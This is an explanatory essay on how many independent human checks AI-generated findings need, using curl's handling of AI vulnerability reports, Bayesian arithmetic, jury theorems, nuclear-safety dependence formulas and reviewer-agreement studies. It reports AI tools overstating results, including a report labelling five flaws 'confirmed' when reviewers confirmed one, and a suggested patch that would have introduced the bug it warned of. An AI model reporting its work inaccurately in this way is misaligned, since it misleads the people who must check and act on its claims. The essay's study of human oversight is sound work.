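# How Many Independent Human Checks an AI Finding Needs Before Anyone Acts on It

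## What counts as a check on an AI finding

An AI finding is a claim by an AI system that someone may act on, such as "this code has an exploitable flaw" or "these two photographs show the same person". A checker is a person who judges whether a finding is true before anyone acts on it. AI systems now produce findings in software security, mathematics, policing and medicine faster than people can check them, so organizations have to decide how many checkers each finding gets and how independently they should work. That decision depends on what a single check involves, which the public records of open-source software projects show in some detail.

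### From report to release

On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported a flaw in curl, a free program and code library that phones, cars, televisions and servers use to transfer data. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source software for security flaws. The flaw was a use-after-free, meaning that curl released a piece of memory and later used a pointer to it. *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, explains that a malicious server could fill that memory with its own data during an upload and make curl run the data as code. The report included a packaged environment in which the maintainers could trigger the flaw themselves.

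Curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it High, the second highest of curl's four severity levels. The team did not rate it Critical because an attack needs an upload of roughly 135 kilobytes, knowledge of the victim's processor type and a sequence of memory allocations that differs from system to system. These requirements make a crash the more likely outcome. The team shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six and shipped the fix on October 14. It could have moved faster but feared that rushing would create new mistakes.

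Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, one person acknowledges a report and the team then accepts or rejects it. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described a team of seven experienced maintainers, several of whom usually work on the same report. They typically question the reporter, run any code submitted with the report and, if the flaw is real, write a first patch, partly to make sure they understand the problem. Their time is short, and by May 2026 more than one report was arriving per day, double the rate of 2025, according to *The pressure* (2026), on Stenberg's blog daniel.haxx.se.

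### Truth, severity and action

The curl team assessed whether the claim in the September report was true, how serious the flaw was, and whether the proposed action was right. A checker can be right about one of these questions and wrong about another, so saying that two people checked a finding is incomplete without saying which question each person answered.

Whether a finding is true depends on how the claim is worded. In November 2026 OSS Scanner sent curl 45 findings, all labelled as security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be "just bugs", three to be not even bugs and one to be completely wrong. So 11% of the findings were true as claims of a vulnerability, but 91% (41 of 45) were true as claims that something in the code needed fixing. The project had also recently raised its bar for the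 lowest severity level, so a few of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

Qualified people who accept a finding can still disagree about its severity. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found that curl might reuse an existing connection whose encryption settings did not match the ones a new transfer required. The curl project's advisory, *CVE-2026-8286* (2026), rates the flaw Low. The software company Red Hat rates it Important in its own *CVE-2026-8286*, with 8.1 out of 10 on a widely used severity scale. The Linux distribution Debian calls it a minor issue in its *CVE-2026-8286* and has postponed the fix in two older releases. For another curl flaw, OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-10536* (2026) carries the project's rating of Low, while *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists it as Critical at 9.8. Some of these differences arise without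 anyone making an error, because curl's maintainers grade a flaw without knowing how people use the software, and Red Hat notes that scores vary with the version and the way a vendor builds it. Adding checkers would therefore not necessarily make the ratings agree.

The proposed action needs its own check. The completely wrong finding in the November batch had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the other patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix. Even when a finding is true, publishing it creates work for others. Curl's library runs in around thirty billion installations, and security teams around the world have to respond to each entry the project adds to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Curl therefore fixes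 some flaws that pose a minuscule risk but declines to issue a CVE for them (*a CVE dispute*, daniel.haxx.se, 2026).

### False confirmations, wrongful rejections and the base rate

A checker can be wrong about whether a finding is true in two ways. A false confirmation occurs when a checker approves a false finding, and a wrongful rejection occurs when a checker rejects a true one. Experienced people make both mistakes. One Friday in April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a report as the seventh vulnerability waiting for curl's next release, then retracted the verdict and filed the report as a plain bug, as Stenberg (2026) recounted in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*.

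How much damage these errors do depends on the base rate, the share of findings that are true before any check. Suppose that an AI system delivers 1,000 findings, of which 800 are true and 200 false, and that one checker gets one in ten wrong in each group. (The error rates are invented, for ease of arithmetic.)

| | True findings | False findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker approves | 720 | 20 (false confirmations) | 740 |
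| Checker rejects | 80 (wrongful rejections) | 180 | 260 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Before the check, 20% of the findings are false. Of the 740 findings the checker approves, 20 (2.7%) are false. Rejections are wrong much more often, as 80 of the 260 rejected findings, nearly a third, are true.

If the same checker reviews 1,000 findings with the base rate of the November batch, about 111 are true and 889 are false. The checker approves 100 of the true ones and 89 of the false ones, so 47% of the approved findings are false, even though the checker is no worse than before. An organization that measured its checkers on one stream of findings and then switched to another could badly misjudge what share of its approved findings are false.

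Base rates do vary this much. A week-long review of curl by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, apparently with OpenAI's models, produced 22 issues, of which the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026) wrote *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. By contrast, outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, including real bugs that a maintainer might decline to fix. These rates also depend on which findings are selected. The essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody can tell whether the successes shown are representative without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output.

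### Rules for combining checks

An organization with several checkers needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. Different rules reduce different errors. The figures below use the same 800 true and 200 false findings and the same one-in-ten error rates, and assume independent checks. Informally, two checks are independent when knowing that one erred on a finding doesn't help predict whether the other did.

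| Rule | False confirmations (of 200) | Wrongful rejections (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20 | 80 |
| Two checkers, both must approve | 2 | 152 |
| Two checkers, one approval is enough | 38 | 8 |
| Three checkers, all must approve | fewer than 1 | 217 |
| Three checkers, majority decides | about 6 | about 22 |

If both checkers must approve a finding, the second reviews the 20 false findings that the first approved and approves a tenth of them, leaving two. The second also rejects a tenth of the 720 true findings that the first approved, raising wrongful rejections from 80 to 152. Requiring both approvals suits cases where acting on a false finding would do more harm than missing a real flaw. If missing the flaw would be worse, one approval may be enough.

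A veto rule, under which any one checker can stop the action, gives the same result as requiring unanimous approval, provided that every checker returns a verdict. If a checker is busy or on holiday and doesn't respond, the missing verdict blocks the action under unanimity but not under the veto rule.

When each of several AI reviewers can veto a finding, they can throw out real flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of whether cheaper models can rediscover flaws that AI systems found earlier, put each candidate through up to three rounds of AI review and then an AI arbiter. The researchers later replayed the recorded verdicts and identified 645 findings that would have survived one or two rounds but were rejected under the full procedure. Seventy of them closely matched real flaws, and 28 more matched in part. The replay gives only an estimate, because later reviewers had read the earlier reviews.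 In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), AI reviewers told to refute findings unanimously rejected a real overflow flaw in the lcms2 software library. The finding survived because the person running the system overrode them.

Taking the majority verdict of three checkers lowers both kinds of error, as long as each checker is right more often than wrong. In *SkillSecurer* (2026), a study of a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in add-on instructions for AI agents, three experts independently reviewed the tool's findings and decided by majority vote which were false positives.

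Arbitration sends disagreements between two checkers to a third person, who decides. With the numbers above, it produces exactly the same errors as a three-person majority, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ. It takes less work, though, since the arbiter sees only 180 of the 1,000 findings. But the arbiter never sees a finding when the first two checkers agree on a wrong answer. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Two of its authors judged AI-written tests independently and a third settled their differences, but the team also collected verdicts from a GPT model and went back to the code and logs whenever the model's verdict differed from theirs. The model's accuracy, 68% to 79%, was too low for the team to rely on it alone but high enough to make these differences worth checking.

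### Rereading evidence and producing it

Arbitration can also be slow, and an arbiter may have no new evidence. In February 2026 a reporter whose finding curl had classed as a bug appealed to MITRE, the organization that decides disputes over CVE entries. MITRE asked curl for its reasons, then asked again in May and June, and each time curl pointed to the same public discussion. On June 24 MITRE reviewed both sides' submissions and ruled for curl, adding another judgment based on material that others had already read.

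Rereading of this kind can catch a slip in reasoning but is much less likely to catch something that the file leaves out. The Mythos report of May 2026 listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and according to its note on method, the AI had re-verified every candidate by inspecting the source code again. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, reports that curl's security team then spent several hours on the five and confirmed only one. The team classed another as a plain bug. The other three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already states, so the evidence against them lay outside the lines of code that the model had reread.

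A checker produces new evidence by doing something that could have had a different result, such as running the code. *VulValidate* (2026) took functions from public collections of vulnerable code and compared labels that people had assigned by hand with the results of an AI agent that attacked each function in a running program. On one collection, the agent and the human reviewers agreed on 71 of 92 functions. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent had confirmed a flaw in a function that the reviewers called secure. The agent also rejected one function that two separate human studies had labelled vulnerable, based on a memory test that included a control to show the test could detect a leak. Neither method is conclusive by itself, but the two matching human labels seem less reliable once a different kind of evidence contradicts them.

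A reproducer, a small program that triggers the reported behaviour, can prove that the software behaves as the report describes. A person still has to look at the documentation and likely uses to judge whether that behaviour breaks a guarantee made to the software's users. The 45 findings in the November batch all came with reproducers, but only five turned out to be vulnerabilities.

Two checkers who read the same AI-written report and run the same AI-written reproducer can both be misled by a single cause, which engineers call a common-cause error. If each checker wrongly approves 20 of the 200 false findings, and both must approve a finding before anyone acts, the number that get through depends on how much their errors overlap. About two get through if the errors are independent, and none if the checkers never err on the same finding. If the same 20 persuasive reports fool them both,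 all 20 get through, as many as with one checker. In each case the organization can truthfully say that two people, each right nine times in ten, approved every finding it acted on, so the number of checks means little unless one also knows how often the checkers make the same mistake.

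## How much certainty each added check provides

When several checkers confirm an AI finding, the chance that it is true depends on the base rate, the checkers' error rates and how often they err on the same findings. This section again uses invented rates. Before any check, 80% of findings are true. Each checker confirms 95% of true findings and 10% of false ones. The organization acts only on findings that every checker confirms.

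### Independent confirmations

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A base rate of 80% means four true findings for every false one, or odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the finding is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A checker confirms a true finding with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.10, so a confirmation multiplies the odds that the finding is true by 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5. One confirmation therefore raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 38 to 1, which is a probability of 38 ÷ (38 + 1) = 97.4%.

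If the checks are independent, each further confirmation also multiplies the odds by 9.5, so the odds after k confirmations are 4 × 9.5^k. The last two columns of the table apply the same rates to 1,000 findings, of which 800 are true and 200 false.

| Checkers, all confirming | Odds that the finding is true | Probability | False findings approved (of 200) | True findings rejected (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
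| 1 | 38 to 1 | 97.4% | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 361 to 1 | 99.7% | 2 | 78 |
| 3 | 3,429.5 to 1 | 99.97% | 0.2 | 114 |

Each confirmation cuts the remaining chance of error to roughly a ninth, so later checks soon have little error left to remove. Per 1,000 findings, the third checker stops fewer than two false ones and rejects 36 true ones that the first two had approved.

A rejection shifts the odds more than a confirmation does. A checker rejects 5% of true findings and 90% of false ones, so a rejection divides the odds by 18. If one checker confirms a finding and another rejects it, the odds fall to 38 ÷ 18, about 2.1 to 1, and the probability falls to 68%, lower than before any check. Two confirmations and one rejection give 95.2%, which is still less certain than a finding checked once and confirmed.

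When the November batch of curl findings are treated as claims of a vulnerability, the odds that any one is correct start at only 1 to 8. One confirmation from the same checkers would raise the probability to 54%, two would raise it to 92% and three to 99.1%. Three confirmations here provide less certainty than two do when the base rate is 80%.

### One mistake that fools everyone

These figures hold only if the checkers' errors are independent, both among the true findings and among the false ones. Suppose instead that 5% of false findings fool every checker, perhaps because the AI's report rests on a plausible but wrong assumption about how people use the software. Call this share c. To isolate the effect of the shared error, keep each checker's total false-confirmation rate at 10%, and let f be the rate at which a checker wrongly confirms the other false findings. Then:

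c + (1 − c)f = 0.10, so f = (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 = 0.0526

All k checkers confirm a false finding if it belongs to the 5% that fool everyone, or if it does not and each of them errs separately. The probability of a unanimous false confirmation is therefore c + (1 − c)f^k:

- With two checkers, it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² = 0.05 + 0.00263 = 0.05263.
- With three, it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ = 0.05 + 0.00014 = 0.05014.

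The checkers still judge true findings independently, so two of them both confirm a true finding with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, and three with probability 0.95³ = 0.8574. Bayes' rule then gives:

- After two confirmations, the odds are 4 × 0.9025 ÷ 0.05263 = 68.6 to 1, or 98.56%.
- After three, the odds are 4 × 0.8574 ÷ 0.05014 = 68.4 to 1, or 98.56%.

With one checker, the probability that an approved finding is true is 97.4%, the same as with independent errors, so an organization that measured only individual error rates would not notice the shared error. With two checkers, 1.4% of approved findings are false, about five times the share under independence. The third checker adds no certainty. Per 1,000 findings, that person stops about 0.5 false ones and rejects 36 true ones.

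Further checkers slightly lower the probability that a confirmed finding is true. It is 98.49% after four confirmations and 97.96% after ten, and after fifteen it is lower than after one. The earlier checkers have already rejected most of the false findings that can be caught, while each new checker still rejects 5% of the true ones, so persuasive false findings make up a growing share of what passes. The decline depends on wrongful rejections being independent. If every checker wrongly rejected the same 5% of true findings, the probability would level off at 98.70%.

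In either case, the shared error limits how certain the result can be, however many people check. At least a fraction c of false findings always passes, so the final odds can't exceed the starting odds divided by c. The limit here is 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 to 1, or 98.8%. At the base rate of the November batch, it is 2.5 to 1, or 71%. An organization that starts from 80% and wants 99.9% certainty has to bring c below 0.4%, or one false finding in 250.

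Reducing the shared error can therefore raise certainty more than adding checkers. If c falls from 5% to 1% and each checker's total false-confirmation rate stays at 10%, two confirmations give 99.5% certainty, which no number of checkers can reach while c is 5%.

### When unanimity lowers confidence

Confidence can fall much faster than in this example. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses police line-ups, where a witness tries to pick the perpetrator out of a group. Using error rates from an experiment with simulated crimes, it assumes that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It adds a small chance that the line-up itself is faulty, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous. In a faulty line-up, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. The analysis also assumes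 that, before the line-up, the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

If 1% of line-ups are faulty, the paper's formula gives a confidence in the suspect's guilt that peaks at 94% after three unanimous witnesses and falls to 52% after thirteen, barely higher than before any witness spoke. If only one line-up in 10,000 is faulty, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

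The fall is steep because the witnesses have poor memories. In a fair line-up, thirteen witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect only about twice in 10,000 trials, whereas in a faulty one they would all pick the suspect about a quarter of the time. Unanimity is therefore evidence that the line-up was faulty, and picks from a faulty line-up are not evidence of guilt. The checkers in the earlier example confirm 95% of true findings, so long runs of agreement are normal and confidence falls slowly. Unanimous approval is more suspicious when a task is hard enough that competent people would ordinarily disagree.

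Gunn and colleagues connect this result to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which the Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if all of them voted guilty. The rule has a statistical rationale, because in their model a defendant is only slightly more likely to be guilty than innocent after 23 unanimous guilty votes. They caution that judges who talk to each other don't vote independently and that the exact curves are unlikely to be right. The model also assumes that a fault makes verdicts completely uninformative. If witnesses in a faulty line-up still picked guilty suspects somewhat more often than innocent ones, confidence would dip and then rise again as more witnesses agreed.

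The same paper applies the common-cause formula to a computer. Cryptographic software often needs large prime numbers and tests candidates with the Rabin-Miller procedure. Each round of the test catches a non-prime at least three times in four, so k rounds let one through with probability at most 4^−k. Sixty-four rounds should bring this down to one in 2^128, a common security target. But a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and make the program accept every candidate. The researchers estimate the probability p of this fault at 2.6 × 10^−13 after a month in memory. The chance of accepting a non-prime is then at most 4^−k(1 − p) + p. This is the expression derived above, with p in place of c and 1/4 in place of f.

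After 21 rounds, the test's own error rate is smaller than the probability of the memory fault, so the remaining 43 rounds barely reduce the total risk, which stays more than 2^80 times the target. Memory that detects and corrects flipped bits removes most of that risk because it addresses a cause of error that all the rounds share.

### Majority votes and the Condorcet jury theorem

Unanimous approval is a demanding rule, and the best-known result on combining judgments concerns majorities instead. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785. In its modern form, the theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and to an odd number of voters. It has two conditions:

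- **Competence.** Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half.
- **Independence.** Whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether the others are.

If voters judge independently and each has the same probability p, above one half, of being right, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes settles near p as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time, and five do so 99.1% of the time. Less accurate voters need far larger groups. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three voters, about 75% with eleven and about 98% with 101.

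The claim that more voters are always better depends on the voters being equally competent. Suppose a checker who is right 90% of the time is joined by two who are right 60% of the time, and all three vote. The majority is right if the best checker is right and at least one of the others agrees, or if the best checker is wrong and both others are right. The probability of a correct majority is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 79.2%, so the organization would do better to rely on the best checker alone.

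The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still violate the independence condition, because common causes can correlate their errors. They may see the same evidence, share concepts and methods, or work in the same distracting conditions. Keeping two checkers in separate rooms stops them from influencing each other but doesn't remove these common causes.

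Treating the common causes as fixed may restore the independence the theorem requires. Among cases where all voters see the same misleading report, for example, their remaining errors may well be independent. But in those cases each voter is probably wrong more often than right, which breaks the competence condition, and adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension between the independence and competence conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the theorem allows for some misleading cases, as long as helpful cases are at least as common as equally misleading ones. Larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off below 1, roughly at the share of cases in which the common evidence supports the right answer.

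In Condorcet's model, each juror in effect has a separate piece of evidence about the crime. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes jurors who all interpret one body of evidence, as they do in a real courtroom, so adding jurors improves the interpretation but not the evidence. Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty and the evidence points the wrong way in one case in ten. However many jurors vote unanimously to convict, the probability of guilt can't rise above 90%, so a court that requires 95% could never convict based on the jury's vote.

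Most teams that check AI findings are more like jurors in a courtroom than the voters in Condorcet's model, because everyone reads the same report. Adding a fifth reader mainly increases certainty that the team has understood the report correctly.

Independent checkers also disagree often, so the rate at which a panel splits can help organizations test whether its members are independent. Three independent checkers who are each right 90% of the time split on 27% of findings. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated that a panel of 20 independent advisers with the same accuracy would have at least two members on each side about 61% of the time, although the majority would be right in more than 99.999% of cases. If a real panel splits much less often than its members' accuracy implies, and neither easy questions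 nor differences in skill explain the gap, that is evidence that the members' errors are linked.

In the same model, if all voters are equally accurate and independent, and each answer is equally likely beforehand, the majority's chance of being right depends only on how accurate the voters are and how many votes it wins by. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, their majority has a 93.8% chance of being right, but if the vote is 8 to 6, that chance is only 84.5%. It would be the same if only two advisers voted and they agreed.

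### The effective number of checks

Sometimes checkers give estimates, such as a severity score from 0 to 10 or the probability that a scan shows cancer, and an organization averages them. One number then summarizes how much the overlap between the checkers' errors reduces the certainty gained from averaging.

Suppose that each of n checkers makes an error with variance s² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter) and that any two checkers' errors have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated in this sense, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of s², one for each checker, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

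s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

With m fully independent checkers, the variance of the average would be s² ÷ m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of checks:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in the 1960s to describe samples whose members resemble one another. As n grows, m approaches 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed the same problem for information sources with correlated errors and found that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low".

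| Correlation r | 2 checks | 3 checks | 5 checks | 10 checks | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.25, three checks count as two independent checks, five count as 2.5, and no number counts as more than four. An organization with three such checkers could reach 2.5 by hiring two more or by lowering the correlation to 0.10. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) uses a different method to derive the same limit, 1/r, where r is the correlation, for equally skilled experts who each state a probability.

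Because overlap greatly reduces what an added check contributes, the best person to add isn't always the most accurate one available. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a 1978 analysis by Hogarth, which found that a new expert is worth more if that person lowers the group's average correlation. The paper also lists correlations between experts' estimates in earlier studies, including 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. These figures can't go directly into the formula above, because r there is the correlation between errors. Two excellent doctors give similar estimates largely because both are close to the truth.

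The formula can also describe yes-or-no verdicts if each is scored as right or wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it this way to nine AI models and obtained about 2.2 effective votes. But the effective number describes an average and is little help in estimating how often every checker approves the same false finding, which the common-cause formula calculates.

In the earlier example, 5% of false findings fool everyone and each checker's total false-confirmation rate is 10%. Any two checkers' errors on false findings then have a correlation of 0.47, so three checks count as about 1.5, and no number of checks can count as more than about 2.1. As checks are added, the probability that the finding is true peaks at 98.56% and then falls. Using 2.1 as the number of independent confirmations in Bayes' rule would overstate that probability, giving odds of 4 × 9.5^2.1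 to 1, or about 99.8%.

The correlation between pairs of checkers doesn't determine how much a third checker adds. Suppose that false findings range continuously from obviously wrong to very persuasive, but none is certain to fool everyone. Under one simple distribution of this kind, the probability that k checkers all confirm a false finding is 1 ÷ (1 + 9k). This is 10% for one checker and 5.26% for two, the same as in the common-cause example, so the correlation is also the same. For three checkers it is 3.6%, whereas in the common-cause example it stays near 5%. The probability that a unanimously confirmed finding is true rises to 98.97% after three checks and 99.54% after ten, whereas in the common-cause example it falls to 97.96% after ten.

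An organization that has used only two checkers cannot tell from their verdicts which of these situations it is in. It would need a sample of findings that three or more people had checked and that it later established to be true or false. Similarly, Gunn and colleagues say that realistic biases in line-ups probably vary continuously in strength, and that the result depends heavily on how they are distributed. They used only two levels of bias because they lacked the data for anything finer.

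### A rule of thumb from nuclear safety

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long had to estimate how often a second person misses what the first one missed. Their best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* sets out five levels of dependence between tasks, from zero to complete. An analyst chooses a level by judging factors such as how closely two tasks are related and how soon one follows the other.

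Each level has a formula for the probability that the second task fails, given that the first has failed. Each formula uses h, the probability that the second task would fail if it were independent of the first. In the table, h is the 10% false-confirmation rate used above, and the first checker has approved 20 of 200 false findings.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the second checker also approves | False findings approved by both |
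|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | h | 10% | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19h) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 2.9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6h) ÷ 7 | 22.9% | 4.6 |
| High | (1 + h) ÷ 2 | 55% | 11 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20 |

If two colleagues read the same AI-written report one after the other and an analyst rates their dependence as high, the probability that the second approves a false finding the first has approved is (1 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.55. The second therefore approves 11 of the 20 false findings that the first approved. If the two still judge true findings independently, both approve 722 true findings, and the probability that a finding approved by both is true is 722 ÷ 733, or 98.5%, close to the 98.56% in the common-cause example.

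Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)h, where a is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. For two checkers with the same error rate, a equals the correlation between their errors. That correlation was 47% in the common-cause example, just below THERP's 50% for high dependence, which explains the similarity.

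When the two checks are highly dependent, the second checker's skill hardly matters. Someone who would wrongly confirm only 1% of false findings when working independently would still confirm 50.5% of those that had fooled the first checker. Even at low dependence, that person would confirm 6% of them.

With more than two checkers, the THERP formula can underestimate how many false findings get through. If an analyst applies the high-dependence formula to each new checker in turn, 11 false findings pass two checkers, about six pass three, and the number keeps shrinking towards zero. The number would not shrink this way for reports that fool everyone, because the tenth reader would be as likely as the third to accept them.

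The percentages also have little evidence behind them. According to Yang and Park, the handbook documented no technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has developed another approach, in which analysts work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

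Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate a from experiments, using records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they present as examples, the estimates range from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, in which both actions failed together only once or twice. The examples include no pairs without a joint failure, which would have extended the range down to zero. Yang and Park also had to take the independent error rate, 0.1%, from another method.

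The same student performed both actions in each pair, so the experiment measured how one person's mistakes follow from each other. This is less like a second opinion than the formula's usual purpose suggests. If estimates from 20% to 100% did apply to two people checking AI findings, then of the 20 false findings that the first checker approved, the second would approve from about six to all 20.

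## What agreement between human checkers shows

An organization can measure how often checkers make the same mistake only on findings it later learns were true or false, and it may have few of those. It can still use the checkers' verdicts to measure how consistently different people judge the same findings, which statisticians call inter-rater reliability.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two checkers review the same 1,000 findings. They both confirm 850, both reject 50 and split on the other 100, with each confirming 50 that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of the findings, but much of that agreement would occur by chance, because each confirms 900 of the 1,000. Two people who each confirmed 90% of findings at random would both confirm 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%.

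Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa depends on the base rate as well as on the checkers. In every row of the table, two checkers each confirm 95% of true findings and 10% of false ones, and their errors are independent.

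| Base rate | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 50% | 0.72 |
| 80% | 89% | 66% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 90% | 83% | 0.41 |
| 98% | 90% | 87% | 0.23 |

At a base rate of 98%, 20 of 1,000 findings are false. The checkers both reject about 16 of these, which shows some skill, but they disagree on about 93 true findings because one of them rejects the finding by mistake. As false findings become rarer, these random mistakes make up more of the rejections and kappa falls. A low kappa on a stream of mostly true findings is therefore weak evidence that the checkers are poor, and comparing kappas between streams with different base rates can mislead.

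Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

For the first pair of checkers, alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44, the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of checkers, findings that some of them skipped, and ratings on a scale. On a four-level severity scale, an analyst can weight each disagreement by the square of how many levels apart the ratings are, so that Low against Critical counts nine times as much as Low against Medium. Like kappa, alpha falls when nearly all findings are true.

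### Expert agreement on hard judgments

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to see whether they would reach the same decision. In 2014, each committee had an area chair and at least three reviewers per paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. They therefore agreed on 74% of the papers, a kappa of 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

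*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees in the 2021 experiment disagreed on 23% of 882 papers. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%, so kappa was about 0.35. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews and that were counted as agreements. Without these, the committees disagreed on 27%. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

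The same experiment shows that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare. If the conference had accepted only the papers that the committees wanted to highlight, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with three in common. The committees would have agreed on more than 94% of papers, but kappa would have been only about 0.08. Rarity probably isn't the only reason for the low kappa, since choosing papers to highlight may be more subjective than judging whether to accept them.

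When the organizers showed senior reviewers the other committee's discussion of a disputed paper, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline. Another 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and 7% said the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. These cases are more like a false confirmation of an AI finding than the borderline ones are, because a proof is either correct or not.

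Researchers agree even less about which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched that of a colleague outside the pair 53% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards the figure was 49% overall, but 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence.

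Human agreement on the 92 comparisons in the finished test is an estimated 77%. The test includes only strongly confident preferences in which the researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale, so the 77% describes unusually clear cases. It measures agreement with one researcher's preference, which counts as the "right" answer in each comparison, although Baig and colleagues call it human accuracy.

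The NeurIPS 2021 committees also agreed on 77% of papers, but they would have agreed on 65% by chance, compared with 50% in TASTE. Kappa is therefore about 0.35 for NeurIPS and 0.54 for TASTE.

Transcripts of the TASTE discussions suggest which disagreements another reader could resolve. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct both. Another 23% came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Adding readers would show how common each view is, but it wouldn't make the researchers agree.

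### Averaging several raters

Averaging the scores of several people makes the result more repeatable. Let r be the reliability of a single rater, meaning the correlation between two raters' scores for the same items. The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average of k such raters:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

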